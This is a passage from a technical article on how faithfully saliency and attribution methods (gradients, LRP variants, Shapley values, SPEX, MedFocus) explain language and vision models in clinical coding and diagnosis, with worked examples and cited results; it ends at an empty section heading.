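Each term contains the difference between two tokens' effects. If all the tokens with noticeable weight have the same effect, the differences between them are 0 and the terms add up to almost nothing. The gradient still reaches the token through its value vector, but it loses the part that reflects why the token received attention. Edin and colleagues found cases of self-repair in every input they examined, with an average of 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. The count also depends on their thresholds for noticeable weights and similar effects.

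Layer normalisation can hide repeated evidence in a similar way. It rescales the vector at each position to a standard size, for instance by dividing it by the root mean square of its entries. Suppose each mention of diabetes adds (1, 0) to a vector that is otherwise zero. One mention gives (1, 0) and two give (2, 0), but normalisation turns both into (1.41, 0). The second mention therefore makes no difference, and the gradient with respect to the amount of evidence is 0. Real vectors also contain other information, so the effect is usually partial.

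### Corrected rules for the backward pass

Several methods keep the efficiency of a gradient but change how it passes through these layers. Most build on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which works backward from the output score, dividing it among the inputs of each layer. If a unit adds contributions of 2 and 1 and has a relevance of 6, its inputs get 4 and 2. The total relevance should stay the same from layer to layer.

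CP-LRP, the method from *XAI for Transformers*, treats the attention weights and the divisor in layer normalisation as constants. This avoids the vanishing gradients, but it ignores the path through queries and keys, so the map can't show which words determined the attention weights.

Achtibat and colleagues' AttnLRP keeps that path. It also treats the normalisation divisor as constant. When two numbers are multiplied, it splits the relevance equally between them to correct a double count. In an example from Edin and colleagues, an input of 3 produces a query of 12 and a key of 15, whose product is 180. Setting the input to zero lowers the product by 180, but gradient times input gives 360 because it counts the full effect once through the query and once through the key.

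For softmax, AttnLRP uses

Rᵢ = aᵢ (R′ᵢ − sᵢ Σⱼ R′ⱼ)

where R′ᵢ is the relevance of the weight on token i and Rᵢ is the relevance passed back to its score. When several tokens carry the same evidence, the part in brackets is close to 0, so this rule does not solve self-repair.

The table shows results from Achtibat and colleagues. The first two columns are for Llama 2 and show how much more the output falls when the highest-ranked tokens are removed first than when the lowest-ranked tokens are removed first. The last column is for Mixtral and shows the share of questions for which the top-ranked token was inside the correct answer in the text.

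| Method | Film reviews | Wikipedia, next word | Top token in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.01 | −0.07 | 3% |
| Gradient times input | 0.12 | 0.18 | 56% |
| Integrated gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 | 68% |
| CP-LRP | 1.72 | 7.85 | 50% |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 | 96% |

The gains over ordinary gradients are large. The last column measures plausibility because it is based on the assumption that the model relied on the answer passage, which Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge is not always true.

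Edin and colleagues propose Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), which combines the rules for normalisation and multiplication with a change to softmax. During the backward pass only, GIM divides the attention scores by a temperature of 2, which makes the weights more even. For scores of 4, 4 and 0 and values of 1, 1 and 0, this raises the gradient for each of the first two scores from 0.0045 to 0.015. The aim is to estimate what would happen if all the tokens with the same evidence lost attention together.

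Edin and colleagues tested GIM on seven language models and six datasets, with a space as the baseline. For the largest Llama model, with 8 billion parameters, average comprehensiveness across the datasets (higher is better) was 0.41 for gradient times input, 0.47 for integrated gradients, 0.65 for AttnLRP and 0.67 for GIM. Average sufficiency (lower is better) was 0.72, 0.59, 0.50 and 0.50, in the same order. On this model, GIM is much better than the two ordinary gradient methods but barely better than AttnLRP.

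Most of the improvement seems to come from the two older rules. On yes-or-no questions with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, GIM's comprehensiveness was 0.72. It fell to 0.49 without the normalisation rule and to 0.47 without the multiplication rule, but stayed at 0.72 without the temperature change. The temperature change did help in some other cases. Edin and colleagues chose the temperature using two of the datasets on which they later tested the method. They call the change a "naive solution" because it assumes every change to the input affects all the interacting scores.

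### Disagreement over the corrected rules

You et al. object that AttnLRP can give two different maps for the same function. For example, suppose a program multiplies 2, 3 and 4 to get 24, and the relevance is split equally at each multiplication. If the program multiplies 2 and 3 first, the numbers receive 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies 3 and 4 first, they receive 12, 6 and 6. In two small image networks that computed the same function in a different order, the AttnLRP maps had a correlation of only 0.79. The integrated gradients maps were identical, as they should be, but this consistency did not make them accurate, since they correlated negatively with leave-one-out scores (−0.37).

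The same researchers found that in BERT, CP-LRP agreed with leave-one-out scores better than AttnLRP did. The correlations were 0.52 for CP-LRP and 0.22 for AttnLRP on the short film-review texts, and 0.26 and 0.25 on full reviews. They conclude that AttnLRP's softmax rule introduces errors, mainly in the middle and later layers.

However, leave-one-out is a questionable reference here. It gives both mentions 0 in the diabetes example, so a method that correctly credited them would disagree with it. On the full reviews, which often repeat an opinion, the leave-one-out ranking did much worse than either LRP method when words were removed in ranked order. It scored 3.14, against 6.36 for AttnLRP and 6.75 for CP-LRP. The evidence favours corrected rules over ordinary gradients, but it doesn't settle which set of rules is best. *Revisiting LRP* adds that earlier LRP methods for transformers ignore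 the signal for a token's position, so they lose part of the relevance they are supposed to preserve.

### Randomisation checks

A saliency map that explains what a model has learned should change when the model's learned weights are replaced with random numbers. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested this on image classifiers by randomising the layers one after another, starting from the output. Plain gradient maps changed. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, produced nearly the same map regardless of how many layers were random.

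Integrated gradients and gradient times input both multiply the gradient by the input, so their maps of a bird photograph still showed the bird's outline after several blocks of layers had been randomised. But randomisation scrambled the signs, so the rank correlation between the old and new maps fell to zero almost immediately when signs were included, though it remained high when they were ignored. A viewer who saw only the strength of the highlights could mistake the random network's map for a real explanation. Text maps that use vector lengths also discard the sign, so they may mislead readers in the same way.

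In a second check, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained the network until it had memorised them. Such a network does no better than chance on new images, yet its integrated gradients maps still showed the shape of a handwritten digit. They argued that if a map stays the same after diagnoses are randomly assigned to CT scans, it can't explain how the scans relate to the correct diagnosis.

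Later work has qualified these results. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the images. If a picture contains only one object, maps from a trained and a random network may both highlight it because there is little else to highlight. When the researchers put several objects in one picture and made only one relevant, plain gradients and guided backpropagation passed the check. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that, on images, every method that leaves the gradients unmodified responded to random weights. AttnLRP and GIM do modify the backward pass, so developers have good reason to run the check on them.

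*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) notes that only two of the original methods fully passed the check, and that numerical measures sometimes found differences between maps that looked alike. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) treats passing as a necessary condition. Passing is weak evidence, because a map can depend on the model's weights and still highlight the wrong words. Someone can also deliberately alter a model's gradient maps without changing its predictions.

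### What the impossibility theorem proves

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that a large group of methods, those that are both complete and linear, cannot reliably show how a model responds to changes near a given input. A method is complete if its attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′). It is linear if, when the model just adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

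The theorem also assumes that the features can vary continuously and that the baseline lies outside the range of changes in question. The set of possible models must be rich enough to include piecewise linear functions, as it is for neural networks of reasonable size.

Consider three models with a single feature. Each outputs 0 at the baseline, where the feature is 0, and 1 at the input, where the feature is 1. The first model's output rises steadily between the two. The second's reaches 1 halfway and stays there. The third's climbs to 1.2 and is still falling when it reaches 1 at the input. Completeness requires an attribution of 1 in every case, but increasing the feature slightly above 1 raises the first output, leaves the second unchanged and lowers the third.

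More formally, suppose a user looks at the attribution and decides which of two local behaviours the model has, for example rising or falling. Sensitivity and specificity are the lowest chances of being right across all models with the one behaviour or the other. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss achieves 0.5 for each, and no rule based on the attribution can guarantee a better combination. This limit describes the worst case, so a method could still work well on the models people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested the methods on networks trained on five tables of data and three sets of images, but not on language models. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tables, but no method did well on images. The researchers also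 found that integrated gradients depended on the choice of baseline, and that there was no way to know the right one in advance.

The theorem doesn't cover plain gradients, because they are not complete, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that plain gradients correctly identify the effect of sufficiently small changes. Complete and linear methods work for linear models, and they might work for other models if developers knew more about the model's structure. The theorem also doesn't directly cover removing a whole word, which is usually what interests a coder. The diabetes example shows a similar problem in that case, since integrated gradients gave the same map for two models that respond differently when one mention is removed.

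Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model on many altered inputs. They calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to test whether a 5% change in any of ten features can move the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms and over 90% of real effects found, provided the output can't change faster than a known rate. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, so the method is impractical for every word in a long note but easy for a narrow question. With two mentions of diabetes, there are only four versions of the record to test: both mentions, the first alone, the second alone and neither. The saturated model returns 1, 1, 1 and 0, and the additive model returns 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.

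## When the model itself does not use the expert's evidence

A map can describe a model accurately and still highlight words that no expert would mark, because the model used other evidence. If a model assigns I10, the hypertension code, because of "ACE inhibitors", a map that highlights those words is correct, and developers would have to change the model to make the map match the words a medical coder would mark.

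### Shortcuts in clinical text

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but that an expert would not accept as a reason. *SHORTKIT-ML* lists well-known cases from medical imaging. Some models used chest drains, which doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung, as a sign of that condition. In another case, the scanner's identity predicted hip fractures perfectly.

Clinical text contains similar cues because staff write notes to care for patients and run a hospital, not to train models. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* notes that health records reflect workflows, institutional practices, coding conventions and patterns of missing data. For example, if only the diabetes clinic uses a certain template, a model can infer the diagnosis from its headings. If doctors order heart monitoring for everyone with chest pain, the order shows what they suspected,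 not what they found. A department's abbreviations can indicate which diagnoses are common there. Some notes contain traces of the label itself, such as a line pasted in from the billing system. More data may not help because, according to the review, large datasets can preserve such patterns and larger models may exploit them more efficiently.

Sakib, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlations and Beyond*, confirmed a shortcut in language models by removing the suspected cue. The models read the social history in hospital notes and classified the patient's drug use as current, past, or none recorded. Among patients with no recorded drug use, Llama-3.1-70B wrongly reported it in 66% of the notes that documented drinking, compared with 29% of the others. The gap could have come from other differences in notes about people who drink, so the researchers deleted the mentions of alcohol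 and ran the model again. The error rate fell from 66% to 55%.

The mentions of alcohol therefore caused some of the errors, but deleting them closed less than a third of the 37-point gap. Something else in those notes probably accounts for the rest. Training on labelled notes weakened the shortcut but did not eliminate it. In a smaller Llama model, training reduced the error rate on notes that documented drinking from 73% to 32%, and deleting the mentions of alcohol then reduced it to 27%. An accurate map of one of these errors might highlight "two beers a week", which an expert looking for drug use would reject as evidence.

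The model can also use a cue from outside the note. Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, asked Llama 3.1 8B whether discharge summaries showed each of 16 diseases. They ran every summary twice, changing only the patient's gender in the prompt. Gender is not evidence for any of these diagnoses, yet the answer changed for 25% of the summaries on average, ranging from 10% for gout to 53% for hypertension. Some of these changes may have other causes. One of the two prompts probably contradicted the "he" or "she" in the summary, and a small model might also change its answer after a meaningless edit.

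Finding a cue in the training data does not prove that a model uses it. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) tests separately whether a cue is linked to a label and whether the classifier uses it, on non-clinical text. In one dataset, the classifier has to decide whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" appears. A language model proposes such cues, and statistical tests keep those that are linked to a label. Another language model then rewrites the text to remove the cue without changing the correct answer. If the classifier's probability for the linked label falls consistently, the classifier was using the cue. On film reviews, some cues predicted the label, but this test found none that the classifier used.

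### When physicians and models choose different sentences

*MedPAIR* (Hao, Alhamoud and colleagues, 2025) compared the sentences that physicians and language models rely on in medical exam questions. Each question describes a patient in about 21 sentences on average and offers four or ten possible answers. The physicians were 36 trainees, all medical students or further along. They chose an answer, then rated each sentence as highly relevant, of low relevance or irrelevant.

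At least three trainees worked on each question. Hao and colleagues kept the ratings only when the trainee had answered correctly, which was the case for 2,918 of 6,224 responses, and combined them by majority vote. They started with 2,000 questions and ended with 1,300 that had a correct response and at least one sentence to remove. (The *MedPAIR* project page reports 2,000 annotated questions and a pooled accuracy comparison on 933, so its results come from a different sample.)

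The researchers obtained the models' choices in two ways. They gave GPT-4o the same instructions as the trainees, three times per question, and took the majority rating. Like any explanation a model writes itself, these ratings may be unfaithful. For three open models, they used ContextCite, a method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024. It runs the model on many versions of the text with random sentences left out, and records how probable the original answer is each time. It then fits a linear model:

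log-odds of the answer ≈ b + Σᵢ wᵢzᵢ

Here zᵢ is 1 if sentence i is present and 0 if it is missing, b is a constant, and wᵢ is the sentence's score. If "He has crushing chest pain" raises the log-odds by 3 and "He lives with his sister" raises them by 0.1, the scores are 3 and 0.1. ContextCite is similar to LIME, but applied to sentences instead of words. It does not use attention weights, although Hao and colleagues describe its scores as approximating the model's attention.

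If the trainees had marked k sentences as highly relevant, Hao and colleagues took the k sentences with the highest ContextCite scores. The table shows how well each model's top-scoring sentences matched the trainees'.

| Model | Source of the choices | Agreement with trainees |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-70B | ContextCite | 66% |
| Qwen-14B | ContextCite | 56% |
| GPT-4o | Its own ratings | 48% |
| Qwen-72B | ContextCite | 45% |

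These figures include agreement by chance. If the trainees marked 10 of 21 sentences, a random choice of 10 would include 48% of the sentences they marked on average, so the lower figures in the table may be no better than chance.

Hao and colleagues then kept only the sentences that the trainees had rated highly relevant and asked the models again. They also gave GPT-4o the sentences that it and two of the other models had chosen. The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy on the full text of four sets of questions, and the change in percentage points with each selection.

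| Text given to GPT-4o | MMLU | JAMA | MedBullets | MedXpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 95.6% | 68.5% | 74.5% | 16.4% |
| Trainees' choice | +0.8 | +10.2 | +9.6 | +24.8 |
| GPT-4o's own choice | +1.8 | +10.4 | +8.6 | +8.8 |
| Qwen-72B's choice | −1.8 | +4.0 | +2.3 | +24.6 |
| Llama-70B's choice | −2.4 | +0.7 | +0.1 | +22.4 |

The model improved when given only the sentences the trainees selected, which suggests that the other sentences had distracted it. However, the trainees rated the sentences after choosing the correct answer, so the ones they kept may point towards it. A doctor who doesn't yet know the diagnosis couldn't shorten a note in the same way. On MedXpertQA, GPT-4o also improved almost as much with the sentences Qwen-72B selected as with the trainees', although the two selections agreed only 52% of the time. Agreement with experts therefore can't be the main reason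 for the improvement there.

The answers that changed from right to wrong are better evidence that a model relied on something the trainees did not. Hao and colleagues call the share of correct answers lost this way the spurious rate. Across the four sets, it ranged from 2.1% to 6.5% for GPT-4o and from 8.8% to 18.5% for Qwen-14B. The lower rates could be noise, since accuracy varied by up to 10% when researchers repeated the same prompts in work that Hao and colleagues cite.

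"Spurious" is also too strong for some of these cases. Under the trainees' instructions, low relevance included minor clues that help rule out other answers, and a model that needs such a clue may be reasoning well. A correct answer on both versions also does not prove that the model and the trainees used the same sentences. The model may have needed only one of them, or it may have seen the question during training.

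### Testing maps where the model does use the expert's evidence

When ContextCite and the trainees disagree, either the model used other sentences or ContextCite misidentified the ones it used. *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (Xiong, Jin and colleagues, 2026) avoided this ambiguity by first finding cases where the model depended on the expert's evidence, though that evidence was in images rather than text.

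Xiong and colleagues used three collections of chest X-rays in which experts had drawn boxes around findings. They turned the findings into 6,170 questions, such as "Is there evidence of cardiomegaly in the image?", and tested six vision-language models with 3 to 12 billion parameters on them. They discarded the wrong answers. They then used RadEdit, an image-editing model, to remove the finding from inside the box, and kept the case only if the model's answer changed. Finally, they edited the image outside the box and kept the case only if the answer stayed the same.

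In the remaining cases, removing the finding changed the model's answer, so the model must have used the evidence the expert marked. If a map misses the expert's box in one of these cases, the map is wrong. However, the model may also have used evidence outside the box, and a map that correctly highlights that evidence would score lower for doing so.

Few cases passed all the checks. Six models each answered 6,170 questions, giving about 37,000 answers. Of these, 1,880 (5%) passed when the models answered directly, and 2,060 passed when they reasoned step by step first. With direct answers, the share of correct answers that passed ranged from 3.5% for Gemma3-4B to 34% for the medically trained MedGemma-4B, both on the ImaGenome collection.

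Some of the correct answers that failed the checks had causes other than shortcuts. Every question asked about a finding that was present, so a model that tends to say "yes" would often be right without using the image. RadEdit may also have failed to remove some findings. In other cases, the model may have used valid evidence that the box did not capture, such as the width of the heart relative to the chest.

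Xiong and colleagues tested 11 existing methods on the remaining cases. They measured how well the highlighted area matched the expert's box using intersection over union, which is the area the two share divided by the total area they cover. The table shows the results for seven of these methods and for the researchers' own method, MedFocus, when the models answered directly.

| Method | ImaGenome | VinDR-CXR | PadChest-GR |
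|---|---|---|---|
| Attention from one head | 16% | 7% | 14% |
| Attention rollout | 3% | 1% | 3% |
| Integrated gradients | 12% | 9% | 13% |
| GradCAM (gradient-weighted activations) | 34% | 9% | 20% |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 39% | 8% | 23% |
| Model's own description, outlined by MedSAM | 38% | 8% | 22% |
| Occlusion (covering small patches) | 22% | 14% | 21% |
| MedFocus | 54% | 15% | 33% |

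The existing methods did even worse than the table suggests. Gradient-weighted attention covered at least 99.9% of the expert's boxes on average, but only because it highlighted almost the whole image, so its score is about what a method would get by highlighting everything. No other existing method beat that score on ImaGenome or PadChest-GR.

The cut-off explains part of the poor performance. Xiong and colleagues converted most maps to boxes by keeping the top 10% of pixels, which is too few for ImaGenome, where the expert's boxes cover about 39% of the image. When they used other X-rays to choose a separate cut-off for each method and model, the average overlap rose from 13% to 26% for integrated gradients and from 14% to 25% for attention from one head. But highlighting nearly the whole image also gives about 26%, so these maps still didn't locate the evidence. Many methods did even worse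 when the models reasoned step by step. The models clearly depended on the expert's region in all these cases, so the low scores are strong evidence that the maps were inaccurate.

MedFocus tests whole anatomical regions instead of scoring pixels. It uses 11 regions, including each lung and the outline of the heart. To locate them, it starts from a normal X-ray with known regions and calculates how to make that image resemble the new one while moving its brightness as little as possible. The calculation allows some brightness to appear or disappear, because disease changes the tissue. MedSAM, a model that outlines structures in medical images, then refines the regions.

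MedFocus next blacks out a box around each region, and around pairs such as both lungs, and measures how much less probable the model's original output becomes:

Δ = Σₜ max(0, log p(yₜ with the full image) − log p(yₜ without the region))

where yₜ is token t of the output. If blacking out the right lung lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.90 to 0.30, Δ is log 3, or 1.10. If blacking out the heart lowers it to 0.80, Δ is 0.12, and MedFocus reports the right lung. If no region reduces the probability by more than a quarter, it reports the whole image. For step-by-step answers, the individual terms of the sum also show which words depended on the region.

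Part of MedFocus's advantage comes from the test's design, because Xiong and colleagues selected the cases by altering regions, which is also how MedFocus works. Its 11 regions come from ImaGenome, the dataset where its lead is largest. On VinDR-CXR, it was barely better than covering small patches. It is also too coarse for small findings, since it may identify a whole lung when the evidence is a single nodule.

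The scores for individual methods may not apply to maps of clinical notes, but researchers could select notes in the same way. They would replace the coder's evidence in each note, keep the notes where the model's score falls, and check that the score stays the same when they edit the rest of the text.

### Why equally accurate models can use different evidence

Training rewards correct outputs, and often several features lead to the same outputs. Suppose that "hypertension" and a blood pressure drug always appear together in the training notes. Let x₁ and x₂ be 1 when they are present and 0 when they are absent, and let the model be

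f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Because x₁ and x₂ are always equal, the training error depends only on the sum w₁ + w₂, and any two weights that add up to 1 fit perfectly. Each training step changes both weights by the same amount, so their difference stays constant. A model that starts with weights of 0.6 and 0 ends with 0.8 and 0.2, while one that starts with 0 and 0.6 ends with 0.2 and 0.8. The two models' gradient maps rank the words in opposite orders, although each map is accurate for its own model.

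The models differ only on notes that contain one feature without the other. For a patient who takes the drug for heart failure and doesn't have hypertension, the first model gives 0.2 and the second 0.8, so only the second wrongly assigns the code. If such notes make up 2% of the test set, the second model's accuracy is only 2 percentage points lower. *Quantifying the Task-Specific Information in Text-Based Classifications* (2021) cites earlier work that calls this problem underspecification, meaning that the training set doesn't contain enough information to distinguish a shortcut from the intended feature.

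The cues a model uses can also depend on the network's design. Ravuru and Srivastava trained BERT and RoBERTa on the same sentence pairs and tested ten cues. BERT used nine of them and RoBERTa used six. Cues linked to contradiction, such as negative words, affected only BERT, so an accurate map might highlight "never" for BERT but not for RoBERTa.

In *When Attention Fails*, Yadav and Subbian (2025) trained 1,000 versions of one clinical network, an LSTM with attention, changing only the random starting values. The network is a time-series model, not a language model, and predicts death and the severity of illness from measurements taken over time. For the same patient, the attention weights varied considerably between versions and were not consistently higher for the same measurements at the same times. Yadav and Subbian conclude that attention is unreliable for explaining clinical decisions.

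Their result has two possible explanations. The versions may have used different measurements, in which case their attention maps should differ, or they may have used much the same measurements and the attention weights did not accurately show which ones. Comparing the weights cannot distinguish between these explanations, but changing the measurements and observing how each version's output changes could.

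*A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (2026) examined faithfulness and concluded that attention explains these clinical models effectively when used properly. The two studies need not conflict. Attention maps may differ between versions of a model, as they did across Wiegreffe and Pinter's eight training runs, and each may still be faithful to its own version.

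### Diagnosing a mismatch

To find out why a map and an expert disagree, one can change the expert's evidence and the highlighted words separately and rerun the model after each change. Suppose the coder marked "hypertension", the map highlights "ACE inhibitors", and the model's score for I10 is 0.90. The table shows the four possible outcomes.

| Score after changing "hypertension" | Score after changing "ACE inhibitors" | Most likely explanation |
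|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.88 | The map is wrong, and the model uses the coder's evidence |
| 0.88 | 0.20 | The map is right, and the model uses other evidence |
| 0.35 | 0.40 | The model uses both, and the map shows only part of the evidence |
| 0.88 | 0.87 | The model needs neither on its own |

The last outcome requires a further test that changes both together. If the score then falls, either one was enough for the model, as with the two mentions of diabetes in the saturation example. If the score stays high, the model is using something else in the note, or it gives a high score to almost any text. Running the model on an empty note helps to tell these apart.

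If a note mentions hypertension four times and the coder marked only one, the edit has to change all four. Replacing words with others that fit the sentence is better than deleting them, because a gap may be unlike the text the model was trained on. The replacement must not be evidence for the code, so "illness" could replace "hypertension" but "high blood pressure" could not.

Comparing an edit with an unrelated edit of the same size shows how much of the effect comes from editing itself. The original answer had an average probability of 0.22 when Xiong and colleagues blacked out the region that MedFocus had chosen, and 0.57 when they blacked out an area of the same size elsewhere. It also helps to repeat the test on many notes, since a model's output can change for trivial reasons.

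If the map is right and the model uses other evidence, someone has to decide whether that evidence is acceptable. The model may have found a blood pressure reading of 170/100 that the coder overlooked, or it may be using the name of a clinic. A second expert who hasn't seen the map can judge whether the words support the code. To test a suspected shortcut more directly, researchers can add "ACE inhibitors" to the notes of patients who have heart failure but no hypertension. If this raises the score for I10, the hypertension code, above 0.5, the model will assign the code to patients who don't have hypertension.

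## What scores on single words cannot express

Even when a model uses exactly the evidence an expert would mark, and a faithful map highlights all of it, the highlights may not show the expert's reason. A score measures how much one word influences the model, but not how that word combines with others or what the note leaves out.

### Negation

Suppose a model detects whether a patient has pain. It outputs 1 for "pain" alone, and 0 for "denies pain", for "denies" alone and for an empty text. These outputs are correct, so anything misleading in the map comes from the scores, not the model.

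Shapley values, the rule from game theory behind SHAP, divide an output among the words. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, describe the calculation as adding the words to an empty text one at a time and recording how much each one changes the output. A word's Shapley value is its average change over all n! orders of adding n words:

φᵢ = (1/n!) × Σ [f(earlier words and i) − f(earlier words)]

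With two words, there are only two orders:

| Word added first | Change from "pain" | Change from "denies" |
|---|---|---|
| "pain" | +1 | −1 |
| "denies" | 0 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | +0.5 | −0.5 |

A heatmap would colour "pain" as evidence of pain and "denies" as equally strong evidence against it. A reader would probably conclude that the note contains some evidence of pain, which another word happens to cancel. Deleting "pain" changes nothing and deleting "denies" raises the output by 1, but the reader might expect the output to fall by 0.5 without "pain" and to rise by 0.5 without "denies".

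The missing information is in the interaction between the words:

f("denies pain") − f("pain") − f("denies") + f(empty text) = 0 − 1 − 0 + 0 = −1

The interaction term for two words is 0 when they act independently. The index that Dhamdhere and colleagues propose assigns 1 to "pain", 0 to "denies" and −1 to the pair. A clinician would say something similar, that "pain" is evidence of pain, and that "denies" means nothing alone but cancels that evidence when the two words appear together.

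Gradient maps have the same difficulty. The function f = x₁(1 − x₂), where x₁ stands for "pain" and x₂ for "denies", reproduces all four outputs. Integrated gradients from a baseline of zeros gives +0.5 and −0.5, the same as the Shapley values. The plain gradient on the full text is 0 for "pain" and −1 for "denies", so the map does not highlight the clinical word.

Real models do not always handle negation this well. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) found in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* that recent language models repeated their original answer in 37–71% of cases when a question was negated, such as answering "Madrid" when asked what is not the capital of Spain. A pain model that ignored "denies" would have an interaction term of 0, so the term can reveal the fault. Dhamdhere and colleagues argue that a sentiment model needs fixing if "not" does not interact with the word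 it modifies.

Negation is common in hospital records, and other phrases also change what a finding means. *ClinicalBench* (2026) reports that 15.7% of 3,943 recorded facts about 43 hospital patients did not simply describe something as present. A classifier labelled 11.2% as absent, 2.4% as possible and 1.8% as historical. *Beyond Negation Detection*, a 2025 paper on such labels, gives "Possible fracture" and "Her mother has breast cancer" as examples. A highlight on "breast cancer" alone would not show whose cancer it was.

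### Scores for groups of words

Reporting interactions between tokens would solve the problem in principle, but there are too many of them. A note of 2,000 tokens has about two million pairs of tokens and over a billion groups of three.

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) makes the search feasible by assuming that only a few groups of words matter. It masks many different combinations of words, runs the model on each result, and uses techniques from error-correcting codes to find the groups that explain the changes in its output. In "Her acting never fails to impress", single-word methods give "never" and "fails" positive scores, as if each were praise, while SPEX finds that together they form a double negative.

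For inputs of up to about 1,000 words or sentences, SPEX predicted the model's output on masked texts up to 20% better than single-word scores did. In one text of 128 sentences, the three sentences that SPEX ranked as the most important group were exactly those that people had marked as necessary for the answer. But Kang and colleagues acknowledge that interactions take people a long time to read and that the method may need too many model runs. With their settings, 1,000 words would take tens of thousands of runs.

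*Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues, 2024) takes another approach, giving each token two scores. It starts from a proof that a single-layer transformer cannot, except in trivial cases, behave like a sum of word scores. Attention averages the value vectors, so without position signals, a text containing only "pain" gives the same output as "pain pain pain", whereas a sum would grow with each repetition. In the paper's experiments, models that use position signals showed the same mismatch.

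Their alternative, SLALOM, gives each token a value, which is its effect when it appears alone, and an importance, which determines its weight in the average. Suppose "pain" has a value of 1 and an importance of 0, while "denies" has a value of 0 and an importance of 5. The softmax then gives "pain" a weight of 0.007 in "denies pain", so the output is correctly close to 0. But "denies" would suppress every other word in the note just as strongly. In "denies fever, reports severe pain", the two scores could not show that the denial applies only to the fever.

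### Findings that are missing

A map can highlight "denies", but it has nothing to highlight when the note never mentions a finding. For example, a coder chooses the ICD code for type 2 diabetes without complications partly because the note records no kidney, eye or nerve damage from the diabetes.

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, showed that image classifiers use the absence of a feature as evidence and that standard attribution maps miss this. They trained a small network to separate pictures with a green pixel from pictures without one. The output for "no green pixel" rose with red and blue pixels and fell with green ones. On a picture without green, integrated gradients highlighted the red and blue pixels, although the absence of green distinguished the class.

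Hesse and colleagues address this by computing the map for the same output on inputs from other classes. On a picture with a green pixel, the map for "no green pixel" gave that pixel a negative score. The equivalent for the diabetes code would be to explain its score on a note that does mention kidney damage and see whether those words lower the score. They tested only image models and leave language models to future work.

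A model can also use the absence of a feature as a shortcut. In one experiment, every benign skin lesion in the training images had a coloured patch beside it. The researchers trained a model not to use the patch as evidence that a lesion was benign, but it still identified only 17% of malignant lesions that had a patch. It had learned to treat a missing patch as a sign of cancer. Penalising this shortcut too raised the figure to 43%.

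### Numbers, order and outside knowledge

*Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (2026) notes that clinical guidelines commonly tie a response to a numerical cut-off or range. A word score does not reveal the cut-off. Suppose one model outputs 1 for temperatures above 38 °C and another only for temperatures above 39 °C, and both output 0 when the note gives no temperature. For a note with "39.5", both output 1, and any method whose scores add up to the change in output gives the number a score of 1 in both models. Yet for a patient with 38.4 °C, the first model would output 1 and the second 0. Conversely, Bilodeau and colleagues show that models that behave identically around an input can receive very different scores for it.

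Many rules also combine several numbers. For *T-FIX*, a benchmark of written explanations, Havaldar, You and colleagues (2025) worked with physicians to list criteria for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. One criterion, called SIRS, requires at least two abnormal signs out of four: temperature, heart rate, breathing and white blood cell count. If a model follows this rule exactly, each abnormal sign has a Shapley value of 0.5 when there are two, 0.33 when there are three and 0.25 when there are four. A fever is therefore highlighted less when more of the other signs are abnormal, even though the evidence for sepsis is stronger.

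Another criterion is the shock index, the heart rate divided by the systolic blood pressure. An index of 1.0 or more is a warning sign, as is a rise of 0.3 from the patient's usual level. A map could highlight a heart rate of 110 and a pressure of 100, but not their ratio of 1.1. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes a more extreme case, a model for which every feature receives an equal share of the output, whatever its value.

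A rise from the usual level also depends on time. The questions in *How Robust Are Large Language Models for Clinical Numeracy?* (2026), such as when a vital sign first exceeded a limit, depend on time too. Every earlier reading matters to the answer to that question because it was below the limit.

Lu and Datta (2022) demonstrated the problem with order in *Order-sensitive Shapley Values for Evaluating Conceptual Soundness of NLP Models*, using sequences of eight symbols. They trained one model to detect a repeated symbol at the start, another to detect two identical neighbours anywhere, and a third to detect any repetition. All three output yes for sequences such as 1 1 2 3 4 5 6 7, and for all three, ordinary Shapley values split the credit equally between the two 1s and gave the other symbols none. When Lu and Datta treated each symbol's position as a separate feature, the scores showed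 that the third model did not depend on order.

In a clinical note, a rash suggests an allergy to penicillin if it appeared after the drug was given, but not if it appeared before. A map that highlights "rash" and "penicillin" would look the same for a model that uses the order of events and for one that uses only the presence of both words.

The rule that connects the highlighted words is usually not in the note. A doctor who records a temperature does not add that two abnormal signs out of four suggest sepsis. A coder who rejects "ACE inhibitors" as evidence of hypertension relies on knowing that the drugs also treat other conditions. A map can only score the text, so readers have to supply this knowledge and may assume that the model used it too.

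### Word scores on discharge summaries

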